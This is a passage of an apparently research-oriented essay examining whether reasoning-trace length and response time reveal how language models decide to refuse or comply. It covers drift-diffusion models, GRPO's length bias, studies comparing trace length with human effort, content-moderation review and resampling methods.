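Response times can also help to separate a person's preference from a leaning they had before seeing the options. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, had 102 people make 200 choices between two divisions of money. For example, the chooser could take 85 instead of 95 so that the other person would get 21 instead of 18. They made 100 of the choices at their own pace, 50 within 2 seconds, and 50 after waiting at least 10 seconds.

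Time pressure made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish. A model in which people start with no lean towards either choice predicts the opposite, because time pressure brings the boundaries closer together and makes choices more random. Suppose a generous person has a drift rate of 0.5 towards giving and starts midway between boundaries that are 2 apart. They give 73% of the time, but only 62% if time pressure halves the distance between the boundaries. If they start 0.3 closer to giving, they give 84% of the time without pressure and 87% with it, because the lean matters more when they need less evidence to decide.

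Chen and Krajbich then estimated the starting points from the untimed choices alone. On a scale where 0 is the generous boundary and 1 the selfish one, the estimate was 0.40 for the people who were more generous under time pressure than after a delay, and 0.55 for those who were more selfish. Individual estimates fell on the predicted side of 0.5 for 70 of the 102 people. Allowing for a lean also improved the model's predictions of untimed choices not used to fit it. An analyst could therefore detect the lean without hurrying anyone, though the estimates are too uncertain to classify every individual correctly.

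Attention is another possible explanation besides a starting lean. *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* (2020) links the effects of pressure to which information people attend to first. Chen and Krajbich suggest that people may look at their own payoffs first, so a fitted lean could partly reflect the order in which they read the screen. For a language model, the equivalent might be the order in which a prompt presents a dangerous instruction and an innocent excuse for it.

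### What these methods need

All of these methods need an independent measure of how attractive the options are. In the money experiments, researchers know the payoffs and can estimate how each person values them. Harmful requests have no equivalent payoffs, but the share of repeated runs in which the model refuses a prompt can serve as the measure. The prompts must also produce both refusals and compliance. Krajbich and colleagues excluded five people who always chose selfishly because they had no generous choices to compare, and a model that refuses a prompt every time similarly provides no compliant responses to compare.

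The measured time has to consist mainly of deciding. If reading and pressing keys add 0.5 to the fair judge's time, and the analyst counts it as decision time, the estimated drift rate falls from 1 to 0.78. Deadlines and forced waits also distort the times. Chen and Krajbich fitted their model only to the untimed choices, partly because people who had to wait 10 seconds may have decided long before they could respond. Tokens after the commitment point in a reasoning trace create the same problem.

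Stronger preferences must also produce faster choices in the task being studied. Hellmann and Pachur tested this in 14 datasets on risky choices, covering 199,157 decisions, and found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably. The drift-diffusion model fitted well when people compared two gambles that each had several possible prizes, but rather poorly when they accepted or rejected an offer. Safety decisions look more like accepting or rejecting an offer than comparing two gambles, so the drift-diffusion model may fit them poorly too.

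If a language model met these conditions, the most informative prompts would be those it refused about half of the time. If its starting point favored neither response, refusals and compliances on such a prompt should take equally long. But if training had moved the starting point halfway from the midpoint to the refusal boundary, and the request looked just harmless enough to keep the refusal rate at half, refusals would take 0.51 on average and compliances 1.13, with boundaries 2 apart. The same gap could also arise if a second process sometimes overruled an initial refusal, or if the model planned its answer inside the trace after deciding to help.

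## What sets the number of tokens in a reasoning trace

Only some of the tokens in a reasoning trace are used to make the safety decision. Planning the answer can use many more, and the total also depends on the model's training, the wording of the prompt and how the provider counts tokens.

### Work on the answer

Suppose a model refuses one request with a trace of 150 tokens and complies with another with a trace of 1,200. In each trace, it uses 100 tokens deciding whether to comply. It uses the other 50 tokens of the first trace to work out how to word the refusal, and the other 1,100 of the second to plan the answer's content and layout. The second trace is eight times as long even though both decisions took the same number of tokens.

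In drift-diffusion terms, the extra tokens are non-decision time. An analyst can subtract the same amount of time for pressing either of two keys, but no single token count works for these two traces. Subtracting 50 tokens from each leaves 100 for the refusal and 1,150 for the other trace, while subtracting 1,100 makes the refusal's count negative.

Answer planning can also look exactly like a starting lean towards refusal. Suppose this model has no lean and is wrong equally often on harmful and harmless requests. Its traces average 1,200 tokens when it complies and 150 when it refuses, whether or not the choice is correct. Errors therefore look slow on harmful requests, where they are compliances, and fast on harmless requests, where they are refusals. Repeating a single prompt doesn't separate the two explanations, because the model still plans an answer whenever it complies. If the analyst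 pools equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the pattern disappears, since errors and correct choices both average 675 tokens.

Error rates can partly distinguish a lean towards refusal from planning. A lean towards refusal makes a model refuse more harmless requests and comply with fewer harmful ones, while planning changes neither rate. But a model could also refuse more harmless requests because the ones in the test were harder to judge.

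Comparing compliant responses only with each other removes the difference between complying and refusing, but the traces still differ in how much planning they contain. If the number of tokens used to decide whether to comply has a standard deviation of 50, and the number used for planning varies independently with a standard deviation of 400, then trace length has a correlation of only 0.12 with the length of the decision, because nearly all the variation comes from planning. Compliance also doesn't always produce the longer trace. A request for a single fact needs almost no planning, and a model that offers safe alternatives when it refuses may plan those at length.

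Tasks with nothing to refuse show how large this component can be. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-mini on planning problems, with and without a human-written strategy in the prompt. The strategy cut the model's reasoning by more than 4,000 tokens per task on average, and strategies generated by a language model cut it by about 2,000. A user who asks for help with a harmful project and supplies half of the plan might shorten the trace in the same way, without making the request any easier to judge.

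The strategy made the prompt longer and the trace shorter, so a long prompt doesn't necessarily produce a long trace. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) found no clear relationship between prompt length and trace length. The kind of task mattered much more. Traces were short for commonsense questions and longer for competition programming and mathematics. Prompt length probably matters when a model has to go through the prompt piece by piece, as in the letter-counting task of Xue and colleagues, where traces grew with the number of letters.

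### How training makes wrong answers longer

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more or less probable according to a reward. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model generates several responses to the same question, and a program checks the final answers. Each response then gets a score:

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

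If two of four responses are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. After normalization, right responses score +1 and wrong ones −1. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right responses and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

GRPO also divides each score by the number of tokens in the response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token if the response has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token if it has 1,000. If a model is going to get a question wrong either way, training discourages the token that ends a 100-token response ten times as strongly as it discourages each token of a 1,000-token response. Over many rounds, the model learns to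 keep going when it is failing. For right answers, a short response gets more encouragement per token than a long one.

When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with GRPO, responses grew steadily longer. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's division by length may explain part of this growth, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with a version that removed the division. At first, responses grew under both methods as the model improved. Under GRPO they kept growing after improvement had slowed, while the corrected version limited the growth. The corrected version also made wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks substantially shorter without reducing accuracy.

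The corrected version also dropped the division by the standard deviation, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of length. But *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation too, reporting that a model trained on both right and wrong responses generated longer outputs than one trained only on right responses. Liu and colleagues also found the flaw in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked. PPO is an older training method whose formula doesn't call for dividing by response length.

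*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same bias but argues that its effect in GRPO is minor, because the pushes from right and wrong responses roughly balance. The paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method. I don't expect the balance in GRPO to make trace length usable as evidence, though.

 

Two opposing pressures on length can cancel out in the average and still make right and wrong answers differ in length, if the questions the model tends to fail on are recognisably different from the others. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar effect in models that handle images as well as text. Hard training questions pushed length up because more of the attempts were wrong.

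If a developer trained safety decisions with the same objective, rewarding right decisions and penalising wrong ones, harmful compliances and over-refusals would both tend to get longer. The extra length would come from the smaller penalties for long errors, but an analyst might conclude that the model struggled before each error. Answer planning would also make harmful compliances long, but it would make over-refusals short, so over-refusals are better evidence of the effect of training. For most commercial models, outsiders don't know which objective the developer used.

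### Lengths learned from examples

A developer can also train a model to imitate another model's traces, and the second model may learn their usual length along with their wording. If the first model typically used 900 tokens on chemistry questions, the second may do so too, even when its own decision depends on a single word in the request.

Training a model to recite the relevant part of a safety policy has a similar effect. If the passage on weapons takes 400 tokens to recite and the passage on privacy takes 150, traces about weapons will be 250 tokens longer even if the model spends the same number of tokens weighing each kind of request. But subtracting the whole recital as non-decision time would be wrong, because the model can use the rule once it is in the trace, and may then find that a request that looked harmless falls under the policy. Developers can also train for length directly,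 as in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*.

The clearest test of learned length comes from mazes. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch to imitate A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. A* keeps a list of cells it could visit next and repeatedly explores the most promising one. The researchers recorded each step as a short line of text, so the length of the correct trace exactly measured how much work a maze required. In one example, the goal is four moves from the start with no walls in between, and the full trace has 25 steps.

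The model learned from 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, all generated with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. On 1,000 new mazes of this kind, it found a correct path 80% of the time, and its traces were visibly longer when A* needed more steps. That relationship disappeared on mazes made by scattering walls at random.

The model did even worse on the easiest problems, grids with no obstacles between start and goal. It solved only 5 of 100, and on some of them it kept generating text until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, and that its apparent link with difficulty comes from approximate recall.

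This is good evidence that length can follow difficulty on familiar problems without measuring difficulty in general. It is weaker evidence that unfamiliarity sets the length. The model failed on 95 of the 100 open grids, so many of those traces may be long because it lost track of the search and never reached a point where it had learned to stop. Comparing only correctly solved mazes would help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of failure. The model also had only about 380 million parameters and had not been trained on ordinary language, whereas a commercial model is trained on a far wider range of problems.

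Still, the result suggests that it would be a mistake to treat trace length as a measure of how hard a safety decision was. A plainly harmful request might get a long trace because its format is unfamiliar, while a subtle one might get a short trace because it resembles thousands of training examples.

Large commercial models can also reason at length without benefit. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count identical items in a row, and measured how long the row could get before a model was wrong more often than right. They compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the median model used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far models could count was zero, though individual models gained or lost a lot. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes don't help much with this task because the items are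 identical, so a model can't tie a running total to its place in the row.

### Instructions about how much to think

Users can change trace length by asking. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, advises adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message to encourage reasoning, or "Answer directly without deliberating" to suppress it. Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording. If the harmful prompts in a test demand an immediate answer and the harmless ones don't, the difference in length may come from that demand.

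Some requests produce no trace. According to Anthropic, Claude may skip reasoning on simple requests at low or medium effort. *Reasoning*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may use zero reasoning tokens on easy prompts even at higher settings, because the effort setting acts as a ceiling. An analyst who leaves out responses without a trace will lose the cases in which the model reasoned least, and may greatly overestimate the average trace length for easy requests.

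Comparing models at their default settings is also uneven, because the default reasoning effort varies. UK AISI lists it as medium for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, high for Claude Fable 5.1, and the maximum for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What providers report

The three largest American providers all hide the raw trace but report its length. The table describes the arrangements for developers in their 2026 documentation:

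| Models | What developers can read | What the token count covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A summary, on request | The full reasoning |
| Claude 5 models | Nothing by default, a summary on request | The full reasoning |
| Gemini 3 models | A summary, on request | The full reasoning |

A summary's length is a poor measure of the trace's length. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes Claude's summaries, and that the billed token count won't match the count a developer can see. Google likewise charges for Gemini's full reasoning but shows only a summary. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared several models' visible reasoning with their token use and found that the visible text from OpenAI and Claude models did not get longer as the underlying reasoning did.

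Nous Research found that reported reasoning token counts were often unreliable, which may affect older studies. Claude's count covered only the visible text, and some other models' counts exceeded the length of the entire response. Anthropic now says its count reflects the raw reasoning, so a researcher who combines old and new measurements of Claude could mistake a change in counting method for a change in behaviour.

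Reported counts may also be rounded. *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that o4-mini used 192 reasoning tokens to say "Hello, world!". The sample record in OpenAI's guide lists 1,024. Both are multiples of 64, which is consistent with rounding to blocks of 64 tokens, but two records can't establish it, and OpenAI describes the count as exact. A better test would be to check whether a few dozen counts from the same model all divide by 64. If they do, rounding to the nearest block would turn the 150-token refusal into 128, an error of 15%, and the 1,200-token compliance into 1,216, an error of about 1%. Rounding therefore matters most for the short traces that people tend to interpret as reflexes.

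Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, matter less. *OckBench* (2025) ran the tokenizers of several mainstream models on the same set of responses, and the totals differed by at most 10%. A difference of that size can't explain the nearly sevenfold gap between o3 and Qwen in Davidson's content-moderation task. But the responses all came from one model, so the totals might differ more for text in other languages or styles.

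A researcher can partly correct for differences between tokenizers even when the trace is hidden. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) converted o1-mini's token counts into Qwen tokens by comparing how the two tokenizers split the visible part of each response. If the visible part has 200 OpenAI tokens and 220 Qwen tokens, the estimate for a hidden trace of 1,000 OpenAI tokens is 1,100 Qwen tokens. This assumes that the ratio is the same for the hidden text, which may not be true if the trace is full of equations and the answer is ordinary prose.

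### Token caps

Developers usually set a maximum number of tokens for a response, and for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models this limit covers the reasoning and the answer together. A model can reach the limit while still reasoning and stop before it has answered. OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer when developers start experimenting with its reasoning models.

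An unfinished trace is neither a refusal nor a compliance, and leaving it out can distort the results as badly as excluding slow participants distorted the cooperation experiments. For example, a model given the same harmful prompt 100 times might, if all its traces finished, refuse 60 times after a short trace and comply 40 times after a long one. If the cap cuts off half of the compliances, 60 refusals and 20 compliances remain. Dropping the unfinished runs raises the refusal rate from 60% to 75%, and counting them as refusals because they gave no harmful help raises it to 80%. The remaining compliances are the shorter ones, so the average length of a compliance also falls.

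Models can reach even a generous token cap. Dai and Fan set the cap at ten times as many tokens as the largest number of items any model could reliably count, but 16 of the 77 models with reasoning on still reached it. When they quadrupled the cap for those 16 models, the median improvement was only about a dozen items.

The remedy is to raise the cap until the results stop changing. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising it from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved the result on 197 of 512 items and worsened none. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 left more than 99% of 1,319 answers unchanged and increased average use by only 2.9 tokens. The guide also recommends recording reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately, so that an analyst can tell whether the cap cut off the reasoning or the answer.

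## Trace length, difficulty and error in reasoning models

Reasoning models tend to generate longer traces on problems that take people longer, although training and answer planning also affect the token count. The match is close when researchers average over many problems of the same kind, but loose for individual problems. Wrong answers also tend to have longer traces, mostly because hard problems lead to both longer traces and more errors. The difference in length is smaller when researchers compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

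### Problems that take people longer

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and reasoning models the same problems from seven tasks. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' reasoning tokens. They didn't use the models' running time because it depends more on the hardware than on the problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, while the ARC challenge took the most of both. In an ARC problem, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out how one grid in each pair becomes the other, and applies the same change to a new grid.

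Hu and Wang (2026) note in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that for DeepSeek-R1, the main model in the study, the correlation between trace length and human time averaged 0.57 within a task. Squaring that gives 0.32, so trace length accounted for about a third of the variation in human times among problems of the same kind. The correlation across tasks was 0.97, which is less impressive than it sounds because it rests on seven averages. A crude measure, such as how much the solver has to write down, would probably also rank sums lowest and coloured grids highest.

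Critics published three replies in the same journal in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues answered each one. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that the original argument assumes the correlations are causal. They changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and found negligible effects on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also generated long traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2. They concluded that its token count may reflect learned templates for how much to write, with little adjustment for the specific problem.

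De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and capture the main dimensions of a problem's complexity. The long traces for trivial sums are consistent with this. If a model generates 300 tokens for 2 + 2 and 330 for 27 + 58, its traces still get longer as problems get harder. But those sums are a reason not to infer anything from a single length, because someone who knew only that a trace was 300 tokens long would never guess that the problem was 2 + 2.

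Yueqing Hu, the first author of the effort study, had earlier argued that traces may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model generate what comes next but doesn't faithfully record the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues answered that a trace's length can track how hard people have to think even if the trace isn't faithful. They are right, but this limits what their finding can be used for. If a model filled its traces with irrelevant remarks but wrote more of them on harder problems, the correlation would remain. The correlation therefore can't show how a model came to refuse a request.

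The psychologist Marin Dujmović compared birds with cars to show that two systems can behave alike but work differently. Both take longer to cover a longer distance, for instance, but they move in different ways. De Varda and colleagues accept this. They maintain that people and models match in where they spend effort, but leave open whether the two use similar methods.

### Does the match depend on the effort setting?

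Hu and Wang ran two GPT-OSS models on six of the seven tasks at low, medium and high effort. The correlation with human times barely changed with effort, though it should have risen if longer reasoning resembled human thinking more closely. On a transformed scale, the average correlation was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. The Bayes factors were all about 0.42, meaning the results were about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it did. This is below the usual threshold of 3 for moderate evidence.

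A bigger problem with the experiment is that the effort setting hardly changed trace length. On arithmetic, the average length was about the same at high and low effort, and on the other tasks the changes were small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang explain in their methods that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length. They still interpret the result as evidence that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens and that the setting only imposes a ceiling.

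The ceiling is a reasonable explanation for the arithmetic traces, since raising the limit doesn't affect a trace that would end before the lower one. But this explanation also weakens the objection from Vankov and colleagues, because if the setting adds few tokens, unchanged accuracy doesn't show that extra tokens are useless.

Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more informative because they don't depend on the effort setting. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder sums in four ways, such as without and with a carry, or with two numbers and three. The harder sums had longer traces on average in 47 of 48 comparisons. People were significantly slower when a sum written in digits involved a carry, but not when the sum was written in words. The larger model's traces showed the same pattern, but the smaller model's did not.

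A habit of writing out each step might produce such specific differences, since a carry adds a step, but general wordiness wouldn't. Lee et al. (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, found something similar in tasks that can be described as a machine moving between states. Reasoning was longer when a problem required more moves, but not when the machine had more possible states. Following twenty instructions on a board of ten squares should therefore take more tokens than following five instructions on a board of a thousand. If safety decisions work the same way, a request that the model has to check against many conditions will get a long trace, and a judgement between two considerations may get a short one even if it is difficult.

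How a model learned to reason also seems to affect whether its trace length follows difficulty. Hu and Wang cite an experiment by Hu and other colleagues in which smaller models learned by imitating the traces of models trained with reinforcement learning. The imitators still generated long traces, but the average correlation between trace length and human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied. Even if one model's trace lengths follow difficulty, an analyst can't assume the same of a model trained on its output.

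### Removing the effect of prompt length

Longer problems take people longer to read and may also give a model more to restate. This could create a correlation between the time people take and the length of the model's trace, even if the longer problems were no harder for either. To address this, Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, statistically removed the effect of prompt length.

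Abductive reasoning means looking for the best explanation of incomplete evidence. In one of Arthur's problems, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers end up having to make something seem like part of the act. The solver chooses whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation. Arthur chose this kind of problem because its form doesn't show how hard it is. With syllogisms, a model might recognise a difficult type and write more without needing to.

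Each of 120 participants answered 40 of the 160 problems. Prompt length had a correlation of 0.67 with their response times, so adjusting for it was important. After the adjustment, the correlation between trace length and human response time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models, with GPT-OSS-120B the highest. Using only the problems that people and models got right made no significant difference, so the correlation didn't come from both taking longer when they were wrong.

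DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, also had a significant correlation (0.20) when Arthur told it to think step by step. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of 0.33, but the difference could easily be due to chance. So part of the match may come from ordinary text generation rather than reasoning training.

Arthur's most useful result for anyone reading individual traces is that the correlation rose when models answered each problem many times. In the main analysis, each model always chose its most probable next token and answered each problem once. When GPT-OSS-20B instead sampled its tokens at random, and Arthur averaged 25 runs per problem, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. It took 19 runs to get a stable estimate. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.32. The increase for DeepSeek-R1 was smaller and not significant.

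Always choosing the most probable token can make a model repeat nearly identical sentences, so the original counts included some extreme values. But Arthur found that removing the most extreme ones hardly changed the correlation, and attributes the improvement to averaging out noise across all the problems. Either way, the length of one trace is a poor estimate of how long a model typically reasons about a problem.

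Reasoning models often match length to difficulty, but the maze experiment by Palod and colleagues and the research covered in The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* suggest that they don't do so automatically. The research covered by The Decoder used a benchmark built from 40 initial tasks and included no proprietary models. The researchers also trained models so that their thinking times added up properly when problems were combined, which improved abilities that the training hadn't targeted.

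### Content moderation

These problems all have correct answers, but many safety decisions have no agreed answer. Davidson's content-moderation experiment, in which people made 27,810 decisions, is closer to those cases. People took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, because they had to look at something else, such as the topic or the replies. The shared slur also lengthened the models' traces.

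The correlation with human times depends on how many decisions Davidson averaged together:

| What Davidson compared | Number of groups | Correlation, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pairs | 27,071 | 0.15–0.19 |
| Pairs with the same slurs, topics and user identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 |
| Pairs with the same slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 |
| Pairs with the same slurs | 28 | 0.85–0.93 |

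For an individual pair, trace length accounts for only 2–4% of the variation in human time. Much of the remaining variation is unrelated to the posts, since people may read slowly or look away from the screen. Davidson estimates that even a measure capturing the main effects of every feature the experiment varied would reach a correlation of only about 0.26, or about 7% of the variation, so trace length does fairly well by comparison.

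The correlations rose only when the pairs in each group shared the features that made a decision easy or hard. When Davidson put pairs into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, so averaging alone doesn't explain the high ones. Trace length can thus show that one kind of case is harder than another, even when it is a very poor guide to which of two similar cases is harder.

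The reasoning text supports the idea that models looked at more information in the hard cases. Davidson had three people examine 200 summaries of reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The summaries mentioned the topic of the posts in 95% of cases where the slurs were the same and 78% where they differed. They also mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs were the same. But Davidson can't rule out that the summaries are justifications written after the choice.

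The size of the increase is harder to interpret. When one post contained a homophobic slur and the other a racist slur, xAI's Grok 4 used more than ten times as many tokens as when it compared a racist post with one that had no slur, while people took 26% longer. This doesn't mean Grok found the first comparison ten times as hard, because token counts and response times can put cases in a similar order without measuring difficulty on the same scale.

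### Would sending long traces to human reviewers work?

Davidson's agreement figures give a rough estimate of how well this would work. For a model near the middle of the reported ranges, disagreement with the human participant might rise evenly from 15% in the fifth of pairs with the shortest traces to 43% in the fifth with the longest. A platform that reviewed only the longest fifth would then find about 30% of the disagreements, compared with 20% if it picked the same number of cases at random. Even if disagreement rose from 5% to 49%, the most favourable combination of the reported figures, the platform would find only 36%. The rule therefore does better than chance but leaves most of the disagreements unreviewed.

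These are also probably not the disagreements a platform most needs to find. Two posts with the same slur may be so similar that two human reviewers would disagree about them as well, and a reviewer who overruled the model would only add another opinion. Review is most useful when people would agree with each other but not with the model. Davidson's data can't identify those cases, because only one person judged each pair.

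Some of the models' mistakes probably have short traces. When the slurs in a pair differed most in offensiveness, the models disagreed with the participant on 3–16% of pairs. Participants may have clicked carelessly on some of these, but if the model was wrong, its mistake was plain, and a rule based on length would rarely flag it. There is good evidence that length can identify difficult *kinds* of case, so a platform could still use it for that. To catch plain mistakes, the platform would also have to review a random sample of decisions with short traces.

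### Length as a warning of error

On tasks with right or wrong answers, a long trace can be a sign that the model's answer may be wrong. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) proposes using trace length this way, which requires no access to the model's internals and no second model to check the answer.

Models also tend to take longer on exam questions they get wrong. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* tested six models on multiple-choice questions about oral and maxillofacial surgery. OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. Three other models were also significantly faster when right. GPT-4o and the quick version of Microsoft's Copilot showed no difference, and both answered in about 0.2 seconds. Response time is only a rough substitute for token count, because it also depends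 on how busy the provider's servers are.

Response times for right and wrong answers overlap heavily. The middle half of o3's right answers took between 1.5 and 3.4 seconds, and the middle half of its wrong answers took between 1.8 and 4.5 seconds, so a three-second answer would be ordinary in either group. Someone with thousands of answers could find more errors by checking the slowest first than by checking at random, but couldn't tell from the time whether a particular answer was wrong.

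A mixture of easy and hard questions can be enough to make traces longer on average for wrong answers, as can a training objective that penalises long wrong answers less per token. Trace length can help find wrong answers whatever the cause, but the cause matters a great deal when inferring that the model struggled or that a shorter trace would have led to a better answer.

### Right and wrong attempts at the same problem

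Han-yu Wang reanalysed the data from de Varda and colleagues to separate the effect of a problem's difficulty from the effect of failing at it. The main test used H-ARC, a set of 400 ARC problems with 4,091 human attempts. The models mostly failed. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for example, got 380 of the 400 wrong.

Without any adjustment, people's failed attempts took about as long as their successful ones, while the models' failed attempts were much longer. Wang then estimated two separate relationships: how successful attempts differ from failed ones on the same problem, and how problems that are usually solved differ from problems that usually aren't. Converted from log units into percentages, the results are:

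| | Successful attempts, compared with failed attempts at the same problem | Problems that everyone solves, compared with problems that nobody solves |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27% longer | 42% shorter |
| Models | 21% shorter | 70% shorter |

Easy problems take people less time, but on any given problem the people who succeed take longer than those who fail. These effects nearly cancel out in the unadjusted figures, which is why success and failure seemed to take equally long. Models produce longer traces on harder problems and, on any given problem, longer traces when they fail. Trace length varies far more between problems than between attempts at the same problem, so a long trace on an ARC problem is mainly a sign that the problem is hard.

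When Wang analysed people and models together, the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people (a difference of −0.66 log units, 95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). This estimate probably exaggerates the gap. Wang's analysis treats a hard problem as lengthening human attempts and model traces by the same proportion, but the table shows that model traces grow much more with difficulty. Some of the effect of difficulty therefore remains in the comparison and makes the models' failures look longer. The separate estimates in the table imply that the models' ratio was about 0.62 times the human ratio.

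Wang's explanation is that people often give up. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. Some people stopped early, and others worked hard and still failed. In theory, another step is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the time and effort the step takes. A person who sees no way forward saves time by stopping. For a model, the only drawback to continuing is whatever penalty its training put on extra tokens, so it may continue long after success has become unlikely.

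Wrong H-ARC traces also contained 0.43 more words such as "wait" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters than right ones of the same length. A token count doesn't capture this information about the attempt.

On INTUIT, a set of short stories that require physical or social intuition, the models' failed attempts were again longer than their successful ones on the same problem. People showed the opposite tendency, but it was so weak that it could be due to chance.

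Cortes, a set of relational reasoning problems with two possible answers, was the exception. Before any adjustment, all six models had longer traces when they were wrong. When Wang analysed the models separately and controlled for the problem, traces were about 36% longer when the models were right. In the joint analysis with people, which estimated each problem's difficulty mostly from human times, traces were again longer when the models were wrong. Each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, so none of these estimates is secure, but the reversals show how much the result depends on the method of controlling for difficulty.

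Wang's data have another limitation, which affects all three tasks. Each model attempted each problem once, so the comparison between right and wrong attempts at one problem is a comparison between different models. Controlling for the problem and for each model's usual length doesn't fully solve this. Consider two invented models with different weaknesses:

| | Rotation puzzle | Counting puzzle |
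|---|---|---|
| Model A | Fails after 2,000 tokens | Succeeds after 1,000 tokens |
| Model B | Succeeds after 1,000 tokens | Fails after 2,000 tokens |

Suppose two models each attempt two puzzles, and failed attempts look twice as long as successful ones. Traces average 1,500 tokens for each model and for each puzzle, so controlling for either the model or the puzzle doesn't change that difference. Yet model A might use about 2,000 tokens on the rotation puzzle every time, including the few times it succeeds. The extra length would then come from how hard the puzzle is for model A, and a long trace would not be a sign that that attempt was going badly. Only repeated runs of the same model on the same problem can distinguish these possibilities.

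Arthur's repeated runs would have allowed a comparison within one problem, but Arthur averaged them to get a better estimate for each problem. Lee et al. come closer to such a comparison. They estimated the trace length at which a model was most likely to solve a given problem, and found that discarding answers with traces far from that length consistently improved accuracy. This suggests that a trace can be too short as well as too long, so a rule that longer means worse would miss some errors.

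### Why refusing and complying are different

The puzzle results don't show that a long harmful compliance is a failed attempt to work out the right response. A model that fails an ARC problem has usually searched for a grid that fits the examples and not found one. A model deciding whether to help has no comparable search to do, since it can refuse or comply at any point. It might also identify the harm at once and help anyway. That decision would be wrong even though the problem was not too hard, and there is no reason to expect the trace to be long.

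The standard of correctness also differs. An ARC problem has one right answer regardless of who trained the model, but whether a model should explain how a particular poison works depends on the developer's policy and on who is asking. If two developers have different policies, the same refusal of the same request can be correct for one model and an over-refusal for the other, even if the traces are identical.

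Of Wang's three tasks, Cortes looks most like a safety decision because it offers only two answers, but the direction of its result was also the least stable. So the puzzle evidence doesn't settle whether harmful compliances should have longer or shorter traces than correct refusals of the same request.

Even with repeated runs, researchers can't compare right and wrong safety decisions as directly as right and wrong puzzle solutions, because either the request or the kind of response has to change. A right grid and a wrong grid take about the same amount of planning to write out, so a researcher can compare successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. When a request is harmful, the wrong response is to comply, which usually adds planning for the answer to the trace. The researcher could compare only refusals, but the right ones would be responses to harmful requests and the wrong ones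 to harmless requests, which may not be equally hard to judge.

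## When in the trace the refusal decision is made

Trace length counts every token up to the end marker, including any the model generates after the outcome is settled. To find out when the decision is made, researchers cut traces short and watch what the model does next, or look for signs of the outcome in its internal activations. Their results place the decision anywhere from before the first token of the trace to its last few tokens. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the prompts and in what the model has to do after the cut.

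### How resampling works

A reasoning model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal in one run and to compliance in the next. A single trace shows only one of these routes. Resampling explores the others:

1. Generate a trace and split it into sentences.
2. Keep the prompt and the first sentence, and delete everything after it.
3. Let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it refuses.
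4. Do the same after the second sentence, the third, and so on.

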